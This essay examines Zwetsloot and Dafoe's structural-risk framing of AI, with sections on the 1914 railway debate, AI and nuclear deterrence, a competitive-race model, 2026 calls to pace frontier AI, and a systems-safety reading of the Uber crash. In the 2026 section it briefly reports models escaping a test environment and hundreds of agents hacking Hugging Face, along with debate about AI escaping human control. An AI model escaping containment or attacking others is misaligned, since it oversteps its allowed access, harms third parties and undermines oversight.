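# Structural risk from AI: Zwetsloot and Dafoe's accidents, misuse and structure framing

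## What the 2019 article argued

Structural risk from AI is the risk of harm that comes mainly from the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use artificial intelligence, rather than from a malicious user or a faulty system. A typical worry is that AI could make a crisis between two nuclear-armed states harder to defuse, even if nobody abuses the technology and every system works as intended. The idea belongs to AI governance, the field concerned with how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set it out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short article for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security.

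Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown University. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed its Center for the Governance of AI, where Zwetsloot was also an affiliate. Dafoe had earlier studied the causes of war, including honour and reputation as motives, and the two took many of their examples from international security.

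Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for policymakers who had only recently taken up AI. By early 2019, governments had announced billions of dollars in AI funding and adopted nearly 20 national plans. Canada and France had launched an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The US Congress had set up a national security commission on AI, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body for ethical principles. Many of these efforts were meant to reduce risk, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that officials would consider too few problems and therefore too few remedies.

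### Misuse, accidents and the end of the causal chain

Most discussion of AI risk at the time sorted harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. The article gives the example of deepfakes (realistic but synthetic pictures, video or audio), which someone could use for political disruption or automated phishing. It also describes a drone that navigates and recognises targets by itself, which someone could use as a mobile bomb. People who worry about misuse stress that the same research can be used for good or harm. They look for ways to keep powerful tools from people who would misuse them, such as reviewing AI papers before publication.

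Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The stakes rise as engineers build AI into vehicles and energy systems, because it is hard to foresee how a complex and opaque learning system will fail. Researchers who work on accident risk try to make systems interpretable, so that people can partly understand an algorithm's behaviour, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not lead to catastrophe.

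Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both lines of work were useful but objected to where they direct attention. Any harm has a chain of causes, and an analyst who thinks in terms of misuse or accident tends to examine only the last link, which is the person who did the deed or the machine that went wrong. The remedies then target the same link: governments write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict plainly dangerous technology, and punish culprits to deter others. The chain is often much longer, so there are more places to intervene.

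An accident investigator could accept the argument so far and just look further back for causes. The article's bolder claim is that a technology can raise the risk of harm even when it works exactly as intended and nobody misuses it. It can change people's situation so that competent, well-meaning decision-makers come under pressure to make dangerous choices. Because such harm involves no culprit or malfunction, an official who sorts cases into misuse and accidents has no category for it.

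### Structure, agency and the one-actor test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the terms "structure" and "agency" from the social sciences. Structure means the environment and incentives that shape what actors choose, and agency means the motives, competence and choices of a particular person or organisation. Work on misuse and work on accidents both concentrate on agency, with a wrongdoer as the agent in the first case and an engineer in the second.

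One way to distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents is to ask whether changing one actor's behaviour would much reduce the risk. In a clear case of misuse it would, because the attack would not happen if the attacker lost either the motive or the access. It would in a simple accident too, where a more patient, competent or cautious engineer could have prevented the failure. In a structural case the risk would stay roughly the same, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche. One can ask what event set it off, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

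The test's result is a matter of degree and depends on which actor one picks. Replacing one engineer at a company may change little, while a different chief executive might change the incentives of everyone below. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote only that "many situations" have this character, and they allowed that one event can have causes of both kinds. This is partly why they spoke of a structural perspective, a way of examining any risk. A dispute arose later over whether structure also makes a separate category of risk.

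For anyone trying to apply the perspective, they suggested five questions to ask of a technology:

1. Does it create overlap between defensive and offensive actions? If so, states will struggle to tell a frightened neighbour from an aggressive one.
2. Does it produce capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses that could easily spread?
3. Does it lead to greater uncertainty or misunderstanding?
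4. Does it give people new ways to profit at the public's expense, or make them choose between a safer system and a better-performing one?
5. Does it make competition look more like a contest in which the winner takes all?

An analyst can answer all five questions without knowing whether anyone means harm or whether the AI systems are reliable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew their AI examples mostly from nuclear deterrence and cyber operations. They also asked the reverse question of how existing pressures shape decisions about AI. Their main example was a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018.

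### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the First World War as a historical example of harm with no culprit and no malfunction. According to what they called a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to both the outbreak and the scope of the war, because interlocking train schedules forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to do it completely or not at all. They gave the example only a few lines and added that historians and political scientists still debate it. The debate matters because this is the article's only past case of a technology that raised the risk of disaster while working as intended.

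The best-known version of the railway argument comes from the British historian A.J.P. Taylor. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives, Derrick quotes Taylor's verdict that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Mobilising meant calling up huge numbers of reservists and carrying them to the frontier by train. Speed had already decided the war of 1870, when, by Derrick's account, Prussia massed 462,000 soldiers against 270,000 French and had more or less won before the armies met. Over the next four decades Europe's track mileage tripled, and the traffic a double line could carry rose from 12 trains a day to 60.

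Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would send most of its army west, defeat France quickly, and then move the troops back across the country by rail before Russia was ready, so the plan depended on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, Gavin's 2017 study of whether the railway story holds lessons for cyber conflict, explains how such planning is thought to have pushed states into war. Each power had a strong incentive to mobilise first. Once one had started, the others had to follow or risk defeat, and troops already moving on tight schedules were hard to turn around, which left little time for diplomacy. German planners also knew that France and Russia were improving their railways and would erase the German lead within a few years, so a leader who thought war inevitable had a reason to want it sooner.

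The events of that summer can be made to fit this argument. A Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum that no sovereign state could easily accept. Russia backed Serbia, decided on secret military preparations on 24 and 25 July, and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. On 29 July, Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned the chancellor in a letter that Germany's neighbours would soon be able to mobilise faster than Germany and that the military situation was becoming "less and less favorable by the day" (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). Because the German plan sent the trains west, a quarrel over Serbia led Germany to invade Belgium to reach France, which brought Britain into the war.

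One episode seems to support Taylor's thesis strongly. Peter Tsouras recounts for HistoryNet that on 1 August the Kaiser came to believe France would stay neutral and told Moltke to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible because nobody can improvise the deployment of millions. A single army corps needed 280 trains. But Hermann von Staab, the head of the army's railway department, heard of this exchange only after the war and took it as an insult. In 1925 he published a book to show that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. If Staab was right, Moltke's belief about the railways constrained the Kaiser, rather than the railways themselves, and a different chief of staff might have given a different answer.

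Historians have become much more sceptical of the timetable story since Taylor's day. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, not because they lost control of events or feared that their enemies would move first. Evidence also suggests that governments could change their schedules when they wanted to. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, in the last days of the crisis they gave up the military advantages of a sudden strike in order to look like the injured party. The French president kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border for this reason. Even the existence of one fixed plan is doubtful. *War Planning*, a Cambridge University Press volume, describes the staffs as anxious and poorly informed, continually revising their plans and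 sometimes reversing them at the last minute.

Gavin concludes, "Railways did not cause World War I." He blames political rivalries and thinks the study of technology should not draw attention away from them. He also points out that the same powers had come through crises in 1905–6, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war. They had railways and mobilisation plans then too, so railways alone cannot explain why 1914 ended differently.

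The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives the most careful defence of a weaker version in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins. He calls it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a negotiation that would normally have ended in agreement, but warns against taking this too far, because the military preparations had also started the negotiation. The German chancellor pressed Vienna to accept a settlement only at three in the morning on 30 July, after he had learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. The danger that made governments bargain also used up the time they had to do it. Dale Copeland, replying in the forum, thinks the order of the mobilisations is a distraction, since Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia.

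Taylor's thesis is therefore hard to sustain, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument does not depend on it, because they called the railways only a contributing factor. Gavin accepts something close to this. He grants that states were more willing to gamble because they hoped new military capabilities would make a war short, and that the railways left less time for good decisions while diplomatic institutions did not change. Mitchell (1992) likewise argues in *The Great Train Race* that railways sped up competition between states but did not lead directly to war.

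If even this modest version is wrong, the effect on the argument depends on which explanation replaces it. If Lieber is right, 1914 looks more like a case of agency, because a different decision in Berlin might well have prevented the war. If Gavin is right that political rivalry was the main cause, the causes remain structural, but technology did little to create them. Neither explanation refutes the logical point that a working technology, used as intended, can make risky choices more attractive. But the argument would lose its evidence that this has happened on a grand scale, since the article's examples of AI changing the strategic environment were forecasts. Neiberg (2018) had cautioned Lawfare's readers that history "can be a good friend of confirmation bias" in *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War*, published eight months before the article.

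### The two recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as a complement to work on misuse and accidents. Their first proposal was to involve more kinds of people. Analysts of misuse were already learning from fields such as biotechnology, and analysts of accidents from machine learning engineers. Many initiatives also included ethicists. But social scientists and historians who study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it were missing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly blamed scholars in those disciplines, who, outside economics, had been slow to take an interest in AI. They said that newcomers would need to work closely with technical experts.

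Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommended spending more time on collective norms and institutions. A single company can do a good deal about accidental bias in its own algorithm, but much less about a race in which holding back means losing. In such a race, the most effective policy, and sometimes the only one, is to change everyone's behaviour together. They named no particular institution for AI but listed what one would require. The parties would have to define the problem in the same way and agree on limits. They would also need the technology to check that everyone respects those limits, and enough political power to punish anyone who does not. Even with all of these, success is uncertain. They cited as precedents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

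The railway case supports this part of the article better than it supports the claim about technology. Gavin was struck by how few forums European leaders had in 1914 for talking with rivals, with allies or within their own governments. He thinks better institutions might have stopped the rivalries from escalating into a great-power war, even if they didn't settle them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted states to start building such arrangements for AI while relations were fairly calm, because states that waited would have to argue about how to negotiate as well as what to do.

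## How AI changes incentives, and how incentives shape AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought writing on nuclear strategy gave the clearest account of how AI could push well-meaning leaders into dangerous choices. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. While both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. States protect this capability by hiding their weapons and spreading them out. The United States has nuclear bombers as well as missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China put some missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

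AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A state with better software could combine data from satellites, sonar and intercepted signals to track submarines, missile trucks and command posts that used to be safe. Its rival would then doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to escalate early, before it lost the means to retaliate, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the scenario illustrative and left open how plausible it was.

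Later writers have put the danger more strongly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the prospect of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI that locates every mobile launcher. Some leaders might act preventively if they saw a rival gaining such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. All of this depends on whether AI can find the weapons.

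### Finding submarines and missile trucks

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem because each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to find every submarine at once. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found only one real improvement. AI can help process the signals from passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, but the gain is gradual.

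Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software gives only limited help in finding submarines. The sea is noisy, and an algorithm that catches fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. The defender can add jamming and decoys. Submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater, and the range at which passive sonar detects them seems to be shrinking. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters, so they are likely to protect a country's own submarines before they threaten anyone else's. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond.

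That reassurance is stronger for some countries than for others. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to US allies, so they operate in defended waters near home. If AI did create doubt about second-strike capability, it would probably affect Russia and China before the United States.

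AI seems more likely to solve the problem of finding missile trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the trucks in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Engineers could train software on pictures of the trucks, including those China parades through Beijing. Even without an exact position, an attacker could bombard the whole search area with nuclear weapons if the software narrowed it enough.

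But the defender can hide a truck cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoys, or moving at night and under cloud. *Hide and Seek*, an earlier doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likewise found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat tracking by space-based radar, and concluded that such radar was unlikely to meaningfully endanger mobile missiles. This evidence is older than the evidence on submarines, and it is narrower because it concerns one kind of sensor rather than everything AI might combine.

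Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case that the optimists are wrong. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses, but it wins if AI automates enough design and engineering to cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines the satellites spot, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

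The disagreement is partly about physics. Pimpale relies on radar that can detect a submarine's wake "in certain conditions", whereas Sanchez looked at space-based sensors and found no real improvement in detection. The larger disagreement is about who has the technology. Stefanick expects the two sides' sensors to improve in parallel, while Pimpale assumes that one country is far enough ahead to build faster than its rival can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on how these speeds compare. They expect deterrence to hold if AI advances gradually but allow that very fast progress could create a dangerous period. A breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence would be especially hard to counter, because the rival might not know it had happened. Given how fast AI is advancing, 20-year forecasts that assume parallel progress deserve some caution.

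Even with a tracking system that worked, a leader would take a huge risk by attacking, because nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine, truck and silo of another nuclear power. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept a claim of complete certainty about where China's weapons were. Analysts also disagree about whether partial success is worth anything. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is nearly pointless because the rest would still devastate the attacker, but US policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as very important. A rival that takes this policy seriously has reason to worry about improvements in tracking, even if they fall well short of perfection.

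The structural argument may only require states to worry that AI threatens their nuclear deterrent, even if it doesn't. Moltke's belief about the railways mattered in his 1914 exchange with the Kaiser, whether or not it was true. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrent to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that precautions could cause accidents, for example if trucks drive faster, states cut back on signals that a rival might intercept, or leaders let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. This is the most credible version of the nuclear case because it doesn't require AI to make the oceans transparent.

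### Cyber operations and the November outages

Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw similar pressures in cyber operations. Many analysts feared that AI would help attackers more than defenders, which would worsen what scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. In this dilemma, a state breaks into a rival's networks early, perhaps only to learn its plans, but the rival cannot easily tell this apart from preparation for an attack. Both states then have reasons to break in first and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

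Whether AI favours attackers is unclear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defenders often gain more from powerful tools, because they can search their own systems for flaws and repair them. Google, for example, has used language models to find security problems in open-source software.

Finding flaws faster can also put pressure on defenders to patch them quickly. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that failures had hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within a week. The US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on work to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials and the companies said there was no evidence linking the month's outages to one another or to a cyberattack.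 If the director was right, the agency's outage is a small example of harm without an attacker or a faulty AI system, because the AI found real flaws and the agency had good reason to fix them quickly. But the example rests on one official's explanation, and an engineer might simply call the outage a badly managed update.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to the economy. AI could favour large companies if its returns grow with scale, displace workers if machines become the cheaper choice, and erode privacy if collecting and selling data becomes easier.

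### Why competitors accept risks they dislike

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to argue that incentives also shape how people build and use AI. A legislature or regulator with the money and expertise can change the incentives for every company in a country at once, but there is no such authority over countries. They gave the example of Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. Work said the United States would adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed".

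Work would rather not deploy the weapons, but he fears being slower than an enemy that does. An adversary that reasons the same way will also hold back, as long as it believes the Americans are holding back. If neither side can check what the other is doing, each may deploy a system that both consider dangerous, and more careful engineering would not remove the reason for doing so.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in another interview that technology opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new tool, others must adopt it or risk losing resources to that group. Many sociologists and historians of technology dislike this kind of argument because it can excuse people who had a choice. Dafoe answered that reformers need to know where the system will resist change, so that they can focus on changes that will last.

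He has also defined competitive pressure more exactly, as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its investment in winning while its rivals' investment stays the same. If luck decides the result, extra effort changes nothing and there is no pressure. The same is true for a competitor that is hopelessly behind or comfortably ahead. Pressure is greatest when the competitors are close and effort makes a large difference. Some then drop out, and the rest invest more in winning and less in other things they value.

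An invented example (not Dafoe's) illustrates this. Each developer divides 100 units of effort between speed and safety, and each unit spent on speed gives up safety that the developer values at 1. The prize is worth 160, and a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort spent on speed. If it puts x into speed and its rivals together put in R, its expected net gain is 160x/(x + R) − x. It will add speed until one more unit raises its expected winnings by only 1, which happens when 160R/(x + R)² = 1. With n identical developers, R equals (n − 1)x, so each puts 160(n − 1)/n² into speed.

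Two developers therefore choose 40 units each. The table compares this with what happens if one or both show restraint.

| Speed chosen by A and B | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 and 40 | about 33 | about 67 |
| 20 and 20 | 60 | 60 |

Both developers would be better off at 20, but one that moves to 20 alone loses about 7. If they agree to move together, either can gain about 7 by secretly returning to 40, so they need a way to detect cheating as well as a promise.

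The example also shows that one actor's restraint matters more when there are fewer developers. With ten developers, each spends 14.4 on speed, for a total of 144. If one leaves, the other nine speed up slightly and the total is still about 142. With three, the total is about 107 and falls to 80 when one leaves. With two, the race ends when one leaves. The one-actor test can therefore give opposite results for an industry with many developers and one with only two or three serious contenders.

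In this model, each developer keeps more for safety when the field is crowded, about 86 units with ten developers compared with 60 with two. More competitors are worse if the danger comes from the overall pace of development, but perhaps not if it depends on how carefully each developer works.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Customers pay extra for safe cars and baby products, so companies advertise safety. On this view, the problem is harm to third parties, because if an unsafe product hurt only its maker and buyers, the market would supply about as much safety as they wanted.

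Dafoe accepts that companies will invest in safety when it helps them win. He uses "safety" to mean the remaining protection, for the developer or the world, that does not improve performance. He also denies that competition erodes safety only when outsiders bear the harm. People may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up in a closer contest, just as the developers in the example give up safety that they value. Harm to outsiders makes the result worse. This answers the objection, but partly by definition, since competition will naturally erode any safety it does not reward. Evidence about particular industries is needed to show how much safety falls into that category.

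Narayanan and Kapoor agree that races to the bottom are common, and cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. These races happened because companies could make others bear the costs of poor safety, and ended when regulators made the companies bear those costs themselves. Their main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these results.

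Four companies (the other is Tesla) are a small sample, and Cruise's fall was due in large part to a regulator rather than to customers. In social media, by contrast, TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds with more algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to act, partly because a social harm is much harder to trace to a feed than a crash is to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI races differ by sector and that each sector needs its own rules.

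Their argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial products, and it supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point that rules can change what competitors find worthwhile. It doesn't apply to Work's problem, because they exclude military AI. They also worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it, but by 2026 the leading companies wanted to slow development.

### The 2026 debate over pacing AI

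In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. They wanted a way to slow all developers down together, rather than have one company stop alone.

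Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his own call for a slowdown in September. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that by then a safety researcher had already resigned publicly, and OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. About 700 of its agents had then hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Two of Amodei's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, also issued warnings.

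In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

As Zwetsloot and Dafoe would roughly have predicted, people who find a race dangerous are asking for rules that also bind their rivals. The proposals also match much of their 2019 list of what cooperation requires. A compulsory wait sets a limit, evaluators can check whether companies respect it, and the power to block training lets the government enforce it. But there is still no shared definition of the problem. In the ABC News article carried by ABC7 San Francisco, analysts disagreed sharply about whether AI could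 escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and one said he had yet to see a compelling account of how it might happen.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable on structural grounds, because established companies would gain a great deal from rules that kept newcomers out, whether or not the rules made anyone safer. In the invented race above, each developer nets 40 when there are two but only 1.6 when there are ten. The rules could also reduce a real danger, though, so the charge doesn't settle whether the plan is good. It matters more whether a small company could afford to comply and whether the evaluators would be independent of the companies they inspect.

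A US law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Pimpale is pessimistic about treaties because a leading country has little reason to join one that benefits only those behind it. He thinks arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty if Washington sees AI mainly as a source of military advantage, but a smaller one if American officials come to believe they could lose control of their own systems, because the US would then also gain from slowing down.

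## How the idea compares with systems safety in engineering

Engineers had worked on a similar problem for decades before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. Their systems safety tradition treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and institutions. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writers in this tradition think investigators stop too soon when they find a careless operator or a broken part. The article names none of these writers and takes the word "structure" from social science, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. The comparison is still useful because systems safety has detailed methods, while the article has a list of questions.

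### Perrow, Rasmussen and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them possible, not because they happen often. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of trouble spreading, in which a badly formatted update to a security tool stopped computers in transport networks and financial markets.

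Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how organisations drift into danger without choosing to. People under pressure to save money and effort find cheaper or easier ways of working. Each change seems reasonable and usually nothing goes wrong, so the margin of safety shrinks until an ordinary mistake can cause a disaster. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Rasmussen's 1997 conclusion that defences tend to degenerate "when pressure toward cost-effectiveness is dominating". Rasmussen's account is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, since competition is one source of that pressure. He also thought the drift was predictable, so managers could watch for it.

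Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour. The controller may be a person, software, a company or a regulator. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process it controls, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate enough model of how the process behaves.

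Leveson and John Thomas then developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method of hazard analysis that engineers can use before anything goes wrong. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps and illustrates the first with a company repairing a steep roof. The same example can illustrate the other three steps.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is a worker's death, and the hazard is a worker near an unguarded edge. The company also draws a boundary around what it can control, which includes this roof but not the neighbour's.
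2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. A site manager tells the crew when to start and where to put fences, and the crew reports on the state of the roof.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An instruction can be unsafe because the manager gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time. Here, the manager might send the crew up before the fences are ready.
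4. **Find the scenarios that cause them.** Perhaps nobody told the manager that the fences were late, or perhaps the manager knew but faced a penalty for delay. The analyst turns each scenario into a safety requirement, such as no work until someone has inspected the fences.

The penalty for delay is an incentive, so an engineer who does the fourth step well will identify some of the causes that interested Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

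### Three readings of the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, although Kroll and colleagues call her a bicyclist. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which came out nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article.

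Viewed as a technical accident, the crash began when the software failed to recognise a person. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never identified her as walking across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

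The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because Uber worried about the car reacting violently to false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when this would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 mph. Better software might have been enough to save her. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from six months later, the car began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided her.

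Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead wrote that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Hiring more or better engineers might have helped, but it would not have removed these pressures.

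The NTSB report corrects parts of this account. The car detected an object but never recognised it as a pedestrian. The car also had two emergency braking systems, and Uber had turned off only the one Volvo installed at the factory. Both companies gave technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, suggest that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore probably right that the system Uber turned off could have saved her, but they dismissed the technical explanation too quickly.

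The NTSB did not mention competitors or the chief executive in its findings. This doesn't refute the account of pressure, since the technical reasons came from the companies themselves. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. The technical obstacle was real, but a company in less of a hurry might have solved it before testing on public roads.

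The NTSB report contains stronger evidence for a structural reading in its account of the human operator, whom the article leaves out. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. The NTSB named the remaining operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

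People are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had not done enough about this. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. A different operator might well have stopped the car that night. But replacing her would have reduced the risk of the whole test programme much less, because her successor would have had the same dull task, alone and mostly unsupervised.

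Under STAMP, the same facts show several controllers failing to keep the car within safe limits. The NTSB organised its analysis around safety culture, but its findings fit STAMP easily.

| Controller | What it controlled | Why control was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Speed and steering | It did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and it could not brake hard just to soften a crash |
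| Operator | The car in an emergency | She was not watching the road, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | Operators and test procedures | They had no safety division, rarely reviewed the video and had removed the second operator |
| State of Arizona | Companies testing on its roads | It required no application, so officials had no safety plan to assess |

Federal oversight was also weak. The national road safety agency invited developers to submit safety assessments of their own work, but it neither required these assessments nor approved the ones it received. The NTSB recommended making them mandatory. It also urged Arizona to have experts review a company's safety plan before granting a permit.

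Dobbe uses the crash to argue against blaming the operator alone. He thinks stricter procedures and checklists, a common response to such accidents, are not enough. An alarm a fifth of a second before impact provides none of what Leveson's principles for designing controls call for: several ways to keep the system safe, enough time and feedback to act, and a chance to notice and reverse a mistake.

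STAMP identifies more places to intervene than the other two readings, but listing weak controls doesn't explain why Uber's managers accepted them. To explain that, an investigator needs evidence about what the company rewarded. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked the right question here, even though they got some of the facts wrong.

### Where the two approaches part

Engineers in this tradition treat competition as a cause of accidents. Dobbe writes that competitive pressure to put new engines on the 737 led Boeing to bypass checks on how the new engines would affect the plane's automatic controls. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft then crashed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could have used the same example to illustrate structural risk.

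Systems safety also recognizes that harm can occur when nothing has malfunctioned, but usually in a narrower sense than Zwetsloot and Dafoe do. Engineers tend to mean that parts can each meet their specification and together do something the owner did not want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view also covers cases where the owner gets what it wanted, such as when a state uses AI to track a rival's submarines and the danger comes from how the rival responds.

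The larger difference is that systems safety usually needs a bounded system, a defined set of losses and someone able to impose constraints. Dobbe advises drawing the boundary to include conditions the designers have some control over. The boundary can be wide, and Rasmussen wanted it to include every level of society, but it must contain someone who can act.

The causes of an accident can extend to international rivalry. In an example that Kroll and colleagues take from Leveson, Cold War pressure led the US Navy to drop safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which was later lost, so that it could return to service sooner. The Navy could have forbidden that shortcut in its own shipyards, but the pressure came from its rivalry with the Soviet navy, which it could not order to slow down.

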